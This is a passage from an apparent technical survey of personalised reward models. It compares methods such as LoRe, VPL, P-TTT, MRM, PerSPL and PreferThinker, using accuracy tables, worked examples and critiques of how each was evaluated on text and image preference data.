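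The way the data was split may also favour personal weights. Because winning images stay on screen in Pick-a-Pic, many of a user's pairs share a caption and an image. Bai and colleagues describe holding out individual pairs rather than whole captions. If an image that won in a training pair reappears in a test pair, weights fitted to that user already favour it, so the test partly measures memorisation. Models with weights common to all users also benefit somewhat when their heads are trained on the same pairs, but they can't fit one person's images as closely. Holding out whole captions would show how much of the gain remains.

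High accuracy doesn't mean that PAT has found the right weights either. In a smaller experiment, Bai and colleagues invented five users with known weights over five ready-made image scores, including a colourfulness measure and PickScore, and fitted weights to 100 choices from each user. The fitted weights predicted 89% to 91% of held-out choices, compared with 77% to 82% for the best single score. But one user's weight on PickScore was fitted as 0.44 when the true value was 0.22, and a weight of 0.11 on an aesthetic score was fitted as 0. Several of the scores overlap, so different weights lead to nearly the same choices. An assistant that showed users their fitted weights as a description of their taste could easily describe it wrongly.

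### Learning the dimensions from text choices

PAT began with a list of visual attributes that people had compiled. The main methods for text instead learn the dimensions and the weights together from preference pairs.

Learning the weights and dimensions together is difficult because the score multiplies them. If the weights are poor, the gradient for the dimensions is misleading, and vice versa, so training can settle on a bad solution. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, first arranges the data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. It then uses singular value decomposition, which approximates the table by the product of two smaller ones, to get rough starting values for the weights and dimensions. Finally, it refines both by maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with a penalty on large user weights. Without the decomposition, results varied much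 more between training runs, especially for new users.

The learned dimensions are not unique. The user above has weights of (1.245, 0.378) on warmth and detail. If we replace those two dimensions with their sum and their difference, weights of (0.81, 0.43) predict the same choices. Changing the weights can undo any invertible mixing of the dimensions, so a learned dimension need not match anything a person would name. After learning their dimensions, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe them by looking at the answers that scored highest and lowest. Some of the descriptions came close to traits the researchers had built into their simulated users, such as formality and conciseness.

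PReF also needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, or the table of judgements is too empty to decompose. PRISM has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues added 50 model-generated judgements for each prompt. On this partly simulated data, with 40 choices per user, using more than six dimensions helped little.

Twenty-eight volunteers also tested PReF. Each compared 15 pairs of answers, which PReF used to fit their weights over dimensions learned from simulated users. In 15 further comparisons, they preferred a personalised version of GPT-4o's answer to the ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because no human had helped to train the dimensions. But the alternative was GPT-4o's default answer, not one optimised for average weights, so part of the 67% may come from changes that most of the volunteers would have liked rather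 than from personalisation.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler set-up. It takes the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes just before its final score, and learns a single linear map from these to the dimensions. A user's weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so each personal reward is a weighted average of a few shared reward functions. This keeps the weights from becoming extreme when a user has made only four choices. But because weights can't be negative, the model needs separate dimensions for long and short answers if some users prefer one and some the other.

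Both methods use records of which user made each choice to shape the dimensions. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested whether that matters. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and simulated users who liked or disliked each one. Their model never saw these properties. It learned 32 dimensions from the simulated users' choices, then fitted weights for 500 new users from 10 choices each and predicted about 70% of their other choices. They also refitted only the last layer of an ordinary shared reward model to each new user, which did no better than leaving the shared model unchanged.

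Training on pooled data doesn't push a shared model to keep information about qualities on which people disagree, because their opposing preferences cancel out. PAT's frozen heads had a separate loss that trained them to track visual attributes whether or not most users cared about them, so personal weights added 8 points even though the heads were trained without user identities. A developer can apparently get useful dimensions from either user identities or a good list of attributes, and PAT's best results came from using both.

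Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a model's average error on its training data can differ from its average error across all users. One part of the bound shrinks as each rater makes more choices, but another part depends only on the number of raters. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest with one choice per rater. That would be too little data to fit anyone's individual weights, so the result is better read as a warning against relying on a few raters who each make many choices.

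### PAL and the search for disagreement

The earlier *PAL* model (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) covered both text and images. It gives each user an ideal point in the space of outputs and scores an output by how close it is to that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes that all users share, so a user's own parameters are again a short list of weights. A second version makes the prototypes depend on the prompt and replaces the distance with an inner product. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the factorised reward.

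PAL's results on real users gave little evidence that personalisation helps. On summaries of Reddit posts rated by paid workers, pairwise accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype for everyone, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. On Pick-a-Pic, PAL roughly matched PickScore using a much smaller trained network, but Chen and colleagues don't credit this to personalisation. They found a large gain, from 75.4% to 95.2% accuracy, only after adding colour filters to the images and inventing two groups of users with opposite tastes in filters.

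They blame the data. The raters in these datasets had followed instructions about what counts as good, and among 12,487 Pick-a-Pic training pairs that more than one user had judged, the users agreed 94% of the time. If that were typical, there would be hardly any personal taste for PAT to learn. But it is hard to reconcile with how often people misjudged other users' choices in Kirstain and colleagues' experiment. The repeated pairs are a small part of the dataset and may well be unusual. PAT also used only users with many choices, and fitted 50 dimensions to them. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they strengthen the case for holding out whole captions.

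### Gains that depend on who runs the test

For text, the evidence is less settled than the individual papers suggest. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, reran several of these methods while testing one of their own. The table compares LoRe with a shared Bradley-Terry model, using results from the LoRe paper and from this rerun. Each figure is the average of two pairwise accuracies, one on users from the training data and one on new users.

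| Data | Users | Bose and colleagues: shared model | Bose and colleagues: LoRe | Lee, Kweon and colleagues: shared model | Lee, Kweon and colleagues: LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | Simulated | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 pairs per training user | Real paid workers | 60.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| PRISM | Real paid participants | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

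On PRISM, a gain of 8.5 points disappeared. Bose and colleagues kept a large pretrained reward model frozen, while Lee, Kweon and colleagues retrained all of a small 0.6-billion-parameter language model. This could explain some of the difference, since good ready-made features leave less to learn from four choices per person. But each team was also testing its own method against rivals, and each found its own best. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either table. Until there is one, the 71.0% looks like the result of a favourable set-up rather than something a developer should expect.

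In the rerun, on PersonalLLM's most varied users, PReF scored 94.4% for people in the training data but only 81.1% for new ones. The shared model scored 90.5% for the same new users.

Another weakness of the simulated results is that the users' tastes are linear by construction. PersonalLLM has answers from eight language models, each scored by ten reward models, and a simulated user is a random weighted average of those ten scores. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users are sums of likes and dislikes. A linear model's success on these users shows that the fitting works, but only the tests on real choices give evidence about whether people's tastes are linear.

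Lee, Kweon and colleagues had a different complaint, that all these methods give a user one definite set of weights whether they have made three choices or nineteen. Their own method, VRF, describes a user by a probability distribution that narrows as consistent choices accumulate, and derives the weights from how close this distribution lies to several shared ones. In training and prediction it also replaces the score gap m with

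m / √(1 + πv/8)

where v measures how much the dimensions disagree about the pair, given the user's weights. If they all favour the same answer by the same amount, v is 0 and nothing changes. If they conflict, the prediction moves towards 50%. VRF reached 61.8% on PRISM, only 1.7 points above the shared model, but its stated probabilities were much more accurate. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. An assistant deciding whether to trust a user's weights or ask another question could make good use of that.

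### When weights are the wrong form

A factorised reward gives each user one weight per dimension and applies it to every prompt, but many tastes depend on the subject. Suppose a user always wants muted colours in portraits and vivid colours in pictures of food, and saturation is the only relevant dimension. If half of their choices are portraits and half are food, the two preferences cancel, the best weight is 0, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If 80% of their choices are portraits, the weight is negative, so the model favours muted colours for every prompt. It then predicts 80% of the user's choices correctly but gets every choice between food pictures wrong.

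The shared model could address this by learning one dimension for saturation in portraits and another for saturation in food, because the scores s(c, x) depend on the prompt as well as the output. But covering five visual qualities across ten subjects would use all 50 of PAT's dimensions, and a user who had only chosen among portraits would have no data on the other 45. PAT's attribute labels also describe the picture without regard to the caption, so only the later alternating training could produce subject-specific dimensions. Alternatively, the user's weights could change with the prompt, which Lee, Kweon and colleagues leave to future work.

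A preference for moderation also causes trouble. With a single weight on saturation, more is always better or always worse, so the model can't represent someone who likes a medium amount. PAL's ideal points can. If a is the user's ideal level and s the image's, the score is

−(s − a)² = −s² + 2as − a²

The last term is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels, leaving a weighted sum of s and s² with weights 2a and −1. A factorised model can therefore also represent a preference for moderate values of s, provided the shared model supplies s² as an extra dimension. Similarly, it can represent a preference for a combination, such as warm colours only in simple compositions, if the shared model supplies a dimension for the product of warmth and simplicity.

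Some preferences may not break down into qualities. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't otherwise care how bouncy, large or colourful a ball is. A model whose dimensions are bounce, size and colour would attribute the choice to whichever of these differed, and would then mispredict this person's choice between two tennis balls. More data from the same user wouldn't fix this, because the shared model would need a dimension for footballs, and it will only learn one if enough other people care about them.

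## Learning a new user's preferences from a few past choices

With only three or four choices from a user, fitted weights depend mostly on the penalty and the starting point. Developers can instead train one model on many people's histories so that it learns to turn a short history into a reward. For a new user, they feed in that person's choices and change little or nothing else. Researchers have tried this mainly on text, and often on simulated users.

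### A hidden vector with a stated uncertainty

Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL) in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. VPL represents each user with a hidden variable z, a list of numbers, so the reward becomes r(x, y, z). A neural network called the encoder estimates z from the user's past choices H as a normal distribution q(z | H), with a mean and a spread for each number. As in VRF, a consistent history can produce a narrower distribution than a vague one.

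Computing the exact probability of a choice would mean averaging over every possible z, which is too expensive. VPL instead maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability:

objective = E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − KL(q(z | H) ‖ p(z))

E is the average over values of z drawn from q(z | H). The logarithm is high when the history leads to a z that predicts the user's other choices. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term measures how much q(z | H) differs from p(z), a standard distribution that is the same for every user.

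The KL term penalises treating a user as unusual. If z is a single number and p(z) has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the penalty is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), where μ and s are the user's mean and standard deviation. For a user with μ = 1.5 and s = 0.5, the penalty is 1.44. When users split evenly on a pair, predicting this user's choice with certainty raises its log-probability from ln 0.5 to 0, a gain of 0.69. The user's description therefore has to help with at least three such choices to outweigh the penalty. Developers can give the KL term a smaller weight, but if the term is still too strong, the encoder learns to output the same distribution for everyone and VPL becomes a shared reward model.

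In the version for language models, a pretrained model turns each past answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers. The encoder combines the two lists for each pair of answers, then merges all the pairs into one distribution. A small network scores a new answer using that answer's list of numbers and a value z sampled from this distribution. The scale of the scores can vary widely with z, which causes problems when they are used to train an assistant. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to a sample of others.

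UF-P-2 is a dataset of answer pairs on which two simulated users disagree. One always picks the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. On this dataset, VPL reached a pairwise accuracy of 74.8% using the small language model GPT-2 and two to eight of a user's past choices, compared with 49.8% for a shared model. The test used new prompts but the same two users as in training. VPL still beat the shared model when a quarter of the labels in the history were wrong. When half were wrong, the labels carried no information, so the two models did equally well.

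The spread also helps in choosing which questions to ask. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the questions expected to reveal the most about z took half as many questions as choosing at random to reach the same performance.

Later tests of VPL are much less favourable. Wang and colleagues found that it scored 50.2% on UF-P-2 with four past choices and a different small language model. An encoder that gave every user the same distribution would produce that score, but so could poor training settings. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested VPL on real people who were not in its training data. VPL scored 64.0% on PRISM and 67.7% on the Reddit summaries, compared with 64.2% and 67.8% for a shared model. VPL's uncertainty estimates may still help in deciding what to ask, but there is little evidence that it predicts real people's choices better than a shared model.

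### Past pairs in the context, and a test with reversed labels

A simpler method, called in-context conditioning, puts the past pairs in the model's context, the text it processes before scoring a new answer. Each pair appears with its prompt, and labels mark the chosen and rejected answers. The developer trains the model on many such histories, and a new user needs no extra parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these models use the labels at all. They gave each model four past pairs and a new pair to judge, then swapped "chosen" and "rejected" on some of the past pairs without changing the answers' text. They kept only swaps after which every simulated user consistent with the altered history would make the opposite choice on the new pair. A model that had learned the user's preferences should therefore change its prediction, but 85.95% of the initially correct predictions stayed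 the same.

The models did use the history. Adding it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, from 48.44% to 97.06% on the UF-P-2 training examples. On new prompts, however, the same model reached only 53.3%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user asked before. The design of UF-P-2 makes this shortcut especially likely. Its two users disagree on every pair, so if a pair appears in the training data once for each user, no model can get both right without the history. Each training example comes with four past pairs drawn from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations, so the four questions can identify the example. The model can then memorise the answer for that example without using the labels on the past pairs. This would give nearly perfect training accuracy but would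 not help with a new prompt.

Real users' questions reveal something about their taste, since a person who keeps asking for proofs probably likes rigour. A model could use these questions to predict a user's choices fairly well and still fail to learn when the user says it has misjudged their preferences.

Explicitly telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. With this instruction, the share of predictions that changed rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2, but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4, a similar dataset with four simulated users. Accuracy on UF-P-4 also fell slightly.

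The models in this test had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. A much larger model might use the labels properly, but GPT-4o's poor predictions in Kirk and colleagues' experiment give some reason to doubt it. The label-reversal test takes little effort, and any developer who relies on in-context conditioning should run it.

### Writing the choices into the weights

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while the model is in use. In P-TTT, Wang and colleagues' version, the labels determine the direction of the change, so they necessarily affect the model.

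Each layer of a language model contains a block that computes a list of activations k and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce its output, Wk. P-TTT takes the activations at the end of each past answer, where they depend on the whole prompt and answer. Call them k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. It also needs a direction v that corresponds to a high reward, which it computes from the weights of the model's final scoring layer. The aim is for the output on the chosen answer to point further along v than the output on the rejected one, so the loss is

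L(W) = −vᵀWk⁺ + vᵀWk⁻ = −vᵀW(k⁺ − k⁻)

The gradient of this loss with respect to W is −v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ. A gradient-descent step of size η subtracts η times the gradient, which gives the update

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The formula uses only quantities the model has already computed while processing the history, so P-TTT doesn't need backpropagation, the compute-heavy part of ordinary training.

For example, let the vectors be k⁺ = (1, 0), k⁻ = (0, 1) and v = (1, 1), and let η = 0.5. Then k⁺ − k⁻ = (1, −1), and the update adds a matrix whose two rows are both (0.5, −0.5). Reversing the label swaps k⁺ and k⁻, so the difference becomes (−1, 1) and the update changes sign, making both rows (−0.5, 0.5).

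Suppose two new answers, A and B, have activations (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6), and the scoring layer's weights are also (1, 1). The original update changes A's score by +0.8 and B's by −0.4, which shifts the gap by 1.2 in A's favour. The reversed update shifts it by the same amount in B's favour. If B leads by 0.5 under the shared model, A leads by 0.7 with the user's real history and B leads by 1.7 with the reversed history. But if A leads by 2 under the shared model, A stays ahead either way. In this simple case, reversing the labels always reverses the correction, but it changes the prediction only if the correction is larger than the shared model's gap. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, P-TTT changed its prediction in 77.81% of cases.

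The algebra also shows how P-TTT relates to user weights. If v and the scoring layer are fixed, the correction to a new answer's score is proportional to

(sum of k⁺ − k⁻ over the history) · k

In a single layer, P-TTT gives the user one weight per activation and sets these weights by adding up differences. Unlike ordinary fitting, it doesn't make smaller changes for predictable choices, so a tenth choice that repeats the first nine moves the weights as far as the first did. With a long history, the correction could outweigh the shared preferences. Wang and colleagues used only four pairs per user, so their results don't show whether this happens.

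The table gives their pairwise accuracies with Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Method | What it does with the four past pairs | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | Ignores them | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| In-context conditioning | Puts them in the context | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| PLUS | Summarises them in words | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| GPO | Processes them as lists of numbers | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
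| VPL | Encodes them as a distribution | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| SPL | Encodes them as a vector | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Adjusts user weights from a learned start | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| In-Place TTT | Updates W to predict text | 50.3% | 52.7% | 50.1% |
| P-TTT | Updates W from the labels | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Results with Llama3.2-1B were similar. Across both models and all three datasets, P-TTT beat the best alternative by 3.9 points on average. The contrast with In-Place TTT, which updates the same kind of matrix, suggests that the loss matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues replaced P-TTT's loss with one for predicting text, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1%.

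These are all simulated users of text assistants, and hardly any were new. UF-P-2 has the same two users in training and testing, and UF-P-4 has the same four. On PersonalLLM, half of the test came from 20 new users, but Wang and colleagues report only the combined accuracy. The pairs are also unusually hard for a shared model, which scored 48.8% on PersonalLLM here but about 90% in tests by others. This version presumably focuses on pairs that users disagree about. P-TTT's advantage would be smaller in ordinary use, where people often agree.

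P-TTT is fast, scoring a batch of 32 examples in 2.4 to 4.7 seconds, including the update. In-context conditioning took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long because the model has to process the history again for each new answer. Three steps of ordinary fine-tuning for each user took 6 to 10 times as long. Storage need not be a problem either, because v is the same for everyone and the developer only has to keep each user's summed differences.

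### Learning where to start

Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling or MRM, keeps user weights but trains the model so that a single adjustment goes a long way. It applies meta-learning, which means training a model to learn quickly from a few examples. Each user has weights over just two shared scoring functions, and training repeats three steps:

1. Give a user the common starting weights w₀ and take one gradient step using a tenth of that user's training pairs.
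2. Measure how well the adjusted weights predict the remaining nine tenths.
3. Change w₀ and the scoring functions to improve those predictions, taking into account how they affect the step in 1.

MRM finds weights that work well after one step of adaptation to a user, whereas fitting one set of weights to everybody finds those that work best without adaptation. MRM can also scale up a dimension on which users differ, so that a single step changes the predictions for them more.

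MRM also gives more weight to users whose choices it still predicts badly after the step. It weights each user's loss L by σ((L − τ) / 0.5), where τ is roughly the middle loss in the batch. A loss 0.5 above τ gets a weight of 0.73, and one 0.5 below gets 0.27.

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on real people who were not in the training data. The 1,287 PRISM participants had about six conversations each, and MRM could use half of a new user's conversations, about three, to adapt to that user. It reached 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for a shared model built on the same features. On the Reddit summaries, with 50 pairs from each of 20 new users, it reached 69.0%, compared with 67.8%. The paper's headline figures are higher (65.2% and 69.6%) because they use a newer set of features that the shared model did not have.

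Most of the benefit comes from the meta-learned starting point. When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights without meta-learning, accuracy on new PRISM users fell to 63.1%, below the shared model's. LoRe, which also lacks meta-learning, had the same accuracy. This is the second later test in which LoRe has not shown its original gain on PRISM.

They also claim that MRM works better for the users whose preferences are hardest to predict. Among new PRISM users, accuracy for the worst tenth was 37.9%, compared with 37.2% without the extra weight on badly predicted users. These figures are hard to interpret when each person has few test pairs. If every user had ten test pairs and the model had a 65% chance of predicting each one correctly, the worst tenth would still average about 37% by chance alone, so most of these "hard" users may be no harder to predict than anyone else.

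### Adding answers nobody has judged

Answers are much easier to obtain than users' judgements of them, so *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each user's few choices with a large pool of unlabelled answers. It predicts which of these answers the user would like, then trains on these predictions.

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prepare a model for this, because it fixes only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both pairs are in the right order. But no single threshold separates liked answers from disliked ones, since the rejected answer at 100 scores far above the chosen answer at 1. PerSPL adds a small penalty on the square of each pair's midpoint:

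penalty = ((r⁺ + r⁻) / 2)²

This pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of 0 then works for both. PerSPL has four steps:

1. Train the reward model on the labelled pairs with this penalty.
2. For each user, fit a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that the user would have chosen the answer rather than rejected it.
3. Use the curve to label answers from the pool as liked or disliked, and discard those whose probability is too close to 50%.
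4. Reset the reward model, train it on the real and guessed labels together, and return to step 2.

One user can like an answer that another dislikes. For a new user, PerSPL keeps the shared dimensions fixed and fits only that person's weights. It needs some of the person's real choices to fit them, so it can't help someone with no history.

Xu, Wei and colleagues gave PerSPL 9 pairs per new user on PersonalLLM and 10 on HelpSteer2. The users in both are simulated, but the HelpSteer2 users' choices come from human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. For real people, they used 12 pairs per new user on Chatbot Arena, where people ask questions and compare chatbots' answers, and 50 on the Reddit summaries. PerSPL had the highest average accuracy for new users on every dataset. It reached 95.5% on PersonalLLM, compared with 94.0% for LoRe, and 71.2% on HelpSteer2, compared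 with 70.9% for MRM.

For new users, little of this gain came from the unlabelled answers. Xu, Wei and colleagues removed them in four experiments, two on HelpSteer2 and two on the Reddit summaries. With the midpoint penalty in place, the unlabelled answers had added 0.5 to 1.8 points for users in the training data but only 0.0 to 0.6 for new users, and in three experiments the gain for new users could have been due to chance. The version trained only on labelled pairs still beat LoRe for new users in three of the four experiments. Both use the same kind of scoring layer, so better training settings probably explain some of PerSPL's lead.

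Without the midpoint penalty, unlabelled answers lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 points, so the penalty was essential to using them. Their benefit also depends on which language models wrote them. In a PersonalLLM experiment with a fifth of the labels flipped at random, unlabelled answers added 3.2 points when they came from the same models as the labelled ones, and 0.7 points when they came from two other models.

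### Choosing a method by length of history

The next table shows pairwise accuracy for real people who were not in the training data.

| History per new user | Data | Tested by | Shared model | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 conversations | PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% | Not tested |
| 12 pairs | Chatbot Arena | Xu, Wei and colleagues | 78.1% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
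| 50 pairs | Reddit summaries | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% | Not tested |
| 50 pairs | Reddit summaries | Xu, Wei and colleagues | 64.3% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 70.1% |

The two tests on the Reddit summaries give roughly similar scores for LoRe and MRM but not for the shared model. Personalisation adds about 1 point in one test and 4 to 6 in the other, mostly because the shared model in the second test is worse. Xu, Wei and colleagues' shared model was also weak on HelpSteer2, where it scored 63.2% for new users, compared with 67.4% for the ready-made reward model it was built on. The smaller gain is therefore the safer estimate. The Chatbot Arena result is also uncertain, because that dataset has only 38 users, half of whom are treated as new in each run.

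When a new user has made no choices, a developer has to use the shared model, perhaps with a written profile, and it should remain the default until the user has made about ten. Fitting weights from scratch on so few choices can make predictions worse, as LoRe did on PRISM. A developer who wants to adapt this early should instead take one small step from a learned starting point, as MRM does. P-TTT is a promising alternative with four pairs, but it needs to be tested on real people first.

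With about 10 to 50 choices, user-specific weights over shared dimensions become worthwhile, and PerSPL is a reasonable method if a pool of similar answers is already available. From about 50 choices, ordinary fitted weights beat the shared model in both Reddit tests, and the choice of method matters less. Extra choices also bring diminishing returns. When Xu, Wei and colleagues raised the number of pairs per new user on HelpSteer2 from 10 to 50, PerSPL's average accuracy across old and new users rose by only half a point, which implies a gain of about one point for new users.

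These boundaries are rough and come from text. For pictures, the nearest evidence is PAT's test, which included no new users. How much users disagree matters at least as much as how long the history is. Four choices gave a gain of 25 points when two simulated users disagreed about everything, whereas 50 choices gave about 1 point in Cai and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries. Before choosing a method, a developer should therefore have several people judge the same few dozen pairs and see how often they disagree.

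## Writing out a user's criteria before scoring

Users can't easily check numerical descriptions of their preferences, such as a hidden vector or a weight of −0.4 on dimension 17. Some reward models therefore write out a user's criteria in words, then judge outputs against them. A language model or vision-language model performs both steps and needs no separate training for each new user.

*ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei et al., 2024) was an early step in this direction for images. People commented on a few pictures, and a vision-language model turned their comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, which then steered an image generator. Comments can reveal preferences that choices leave unclear. For example, someone who likes cool colours but dislikes pixel art can say both in a comment, but when choosing, they have to accept or reject a pixel-art picture in cool colours as a whole.

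Twenty people tested ViPer after commenting on 8 to 20 pictures each. For each prompt, they ranked eight new pictures, one of which was generated using their own comments. They ranked that picture first 86.1% of the time when the other seven were not personalised, and 65.4% of the time when the other seven were personalised for other participants (chance is 12.5%). The second figure is better evidence of individual taste because every picture in that test was personalised for someone. The written lists had clearly captured something about each person, although the study tested a generator rather than a reward model.

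### Explaining each past choice

Lee and colleagues' reward model for generated images, PIGReward, uses two copies of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. One, the "preference reasoner", explains the user's past choices, and the other scores new images.

1. The reasoner takes each past choice, consisting of a prompt, the chosen image and the rejected one, and writes an explanation of why the user preferred the first.
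2. The scorer reads these explanations together with a new prompt and two new images. It then names the dimensions on which this user would probably judge them.
3. It scores both images on each dimension and gives its reasons.
4. It adds up the scores and picks the image with the higher total.

The two copies need different training. An untrained model tends to give vague explanations that are much the same for every picture. To improve the reasoner, Lee and colleagues took image pairs from Pick-a-Pic and had the model justify the user's actual choice, then the opposite one. They then used the two explanations as a preference pair for DPO, which makes explanations that fit the user's choice more probable than ones that contradict it.

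GPT-4o wrote complete examples for training the scorer, with dimensions, scores and totals. Lee and colleagues threw away any that picked the wrong image, used fewer than three dimensions or had incorrect totals. They then trained the scorer to reproduce the remaining 4,000 or so examples word by word.

The table gives pairwise accuracy on four datasets from real users. GPT-4o and the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B saw the same past choices as PIGReward.

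| Model | Sees past choices | Pick-a-Pic | PIP | PASTA | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | No | 51.0% | 49.6% | 68.4% | 51.9% |
| UnifiedReward | No | 48.5% | 37.5% | 69.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 61.5% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 46.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGReward | Yes | 63.8% | 77.8% | 75.4% | 84.9% |

PIGReward scores highest on every benchmark, but its lead varies widely. On Pick-a-Pic, its two training stages together added only 2.2 points to the untrained model's score with the same past choices. On PIP it beat GPT-4o by 1.6 points, and the test pairs can't be choices that users actually made, because PIP contains no rejected images. The large gain is on PIGBench, whose prompts were selected to divide people. The PIGBench percentages in the table all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 106. If the test has only 106 pairs, the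 margin of error on the 84.9% is about 7 points either way, which is still too small for luck to explain the lead.

Lee and colleagues' Pick-a-Pic results are puzzling. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic but scored close to chance in their test, whereas it scored 67.9% on the same dataset in Xu and colleagues' test of PreferThinker. GPT-4o scored 46.9% in the first test and 65.7% in the second. Lee and colleagues' pairs may be unusually hard, or their set-up may have put the other models at a disadvantage. Either way, PIGReward's 63.8% can't be compared with results from other papers.

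Lee and colleagues also removed parts of PIGReward. Accuracy on PIGBench was 56.9% with neither the scorer nor the reasoner trained, 58.5% with only the scorer trained, 70.8% with only the reasoner trained, and 84.9% with both trained. On Pick-a-Pic, training just one of them gave little or no benefit (50.0% and 45.6%, compared with 48.9% for neither), and only training both helped. Removing step-by-step scoring from the version with only the reasoner trained cut PIGBench accuracy from 70.8% to 39.6%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model had trouble answering in the required form as well as judging, so the drop probably overstates how much the reasoning contributes.

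Accuracy rose steadily as the number of past choices went from one to eight. This is the result to hope for, because a single choice has many possible explanations and the reasoner will write one even if it is wrong.

### One profile of likes and dislikes

PreferThinker, also for images, looks at all of a user's liked and disliked pictures together rather than explaining the choices one at a time. It writes a profile of likes and dislikes, or several profiles if the user has several tastes, using the five visual elements from which Xu and colleagues built their simulated users. It then scores each new image from 1 to 5 on every element: 4 or 5 for a match with the likes, 1 or 2 for a match with the dislikes, and 3 if neither applies. It picks the image with the higher total.

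For example, take two pictures of a fox and two users. The first user's profile is a sample from the instructions that Xu and colleagues wrote for generating training data:

- **Likes:** manga, blush pink, digital painting, moderate saturation, fine detail.
- **Dislikes:** graffiti art, powder blue, acrylic painting, vibrant saturation, soft detail.

The second profile is invented:

- **Likes:** graffiti art, vivid purple, digital painting, vibrant saturation, fine detail.
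- **Dislikes:** Japanese woodblock prints, blush pink, spray paint, greyish saturation, blurred detail.

Applying the scoring rule by hand gives these results.

| Element | Image A | Image B | First user (A, B) | Second user (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | Manga | Graffiti | 5, 1 | 3, 5 |
| Colour | Blush pink | Powder blue | 5, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Art medium | Digital painting | Acrylic | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
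| Saturation | Moderate | Vibrant | 5, 1 | 3, 5 |
| Detail | Soft | Fine | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Total | | | 21, 9 | 14, 21 |

The first user gets image A and the second gets image B, although both users like digital painting and fine detail. A weakness of this method is that every element counts equally. If the second user cared far more about the medium than about anything else, the profile could not record this, and the wrong image would get the higher total.

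Xu and colleagues trained PreferThinker in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate 60,000 worked examples that Claude 3.7 wrote for simulated users. Claude's instructions contained each user's true profile and the correct answer, so Claude wrote reasoning that led from one to the other without having to work out the user's tastes.

The second stage used GRPO on 20,000 simulated users. For each one, PreferThinker wrote six responses, and each response earned

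reward = 0.7 × profile + 0.3 × format + 1.0 × answer

The answer term is 1 if the model picks the right image, and the format term is 1 if it follows the required layout. The profile term measures how close the predicted profile is to the true one by comparing their wording and by comparing the pictures generated when each is added to the same prompt. Comparing pictures allows different phrases with the same visual effect to count as similar.

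For new simulated users with several tastes, each part of the training raised accuracy, from 64.8% before training to 81.6% after the imitation stage, and then to 89.2% after GRPO without the profile term or 92.8% with it. The profile term requires a true profile for comparison, which only simulated users have. A developer training on real people's choices would have to drop the term or ask people to write their own profiles.

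The next table shows results for users whose profiles were not in the training data.

| Model | Simulated, one taste | Simulated, several tastes | Real Pick-a-Pic users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 72.0% | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| ViPer's scoring model | 93.4% | 80.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| PreferThinker | 96.4% | 92.8% | 65.7% |

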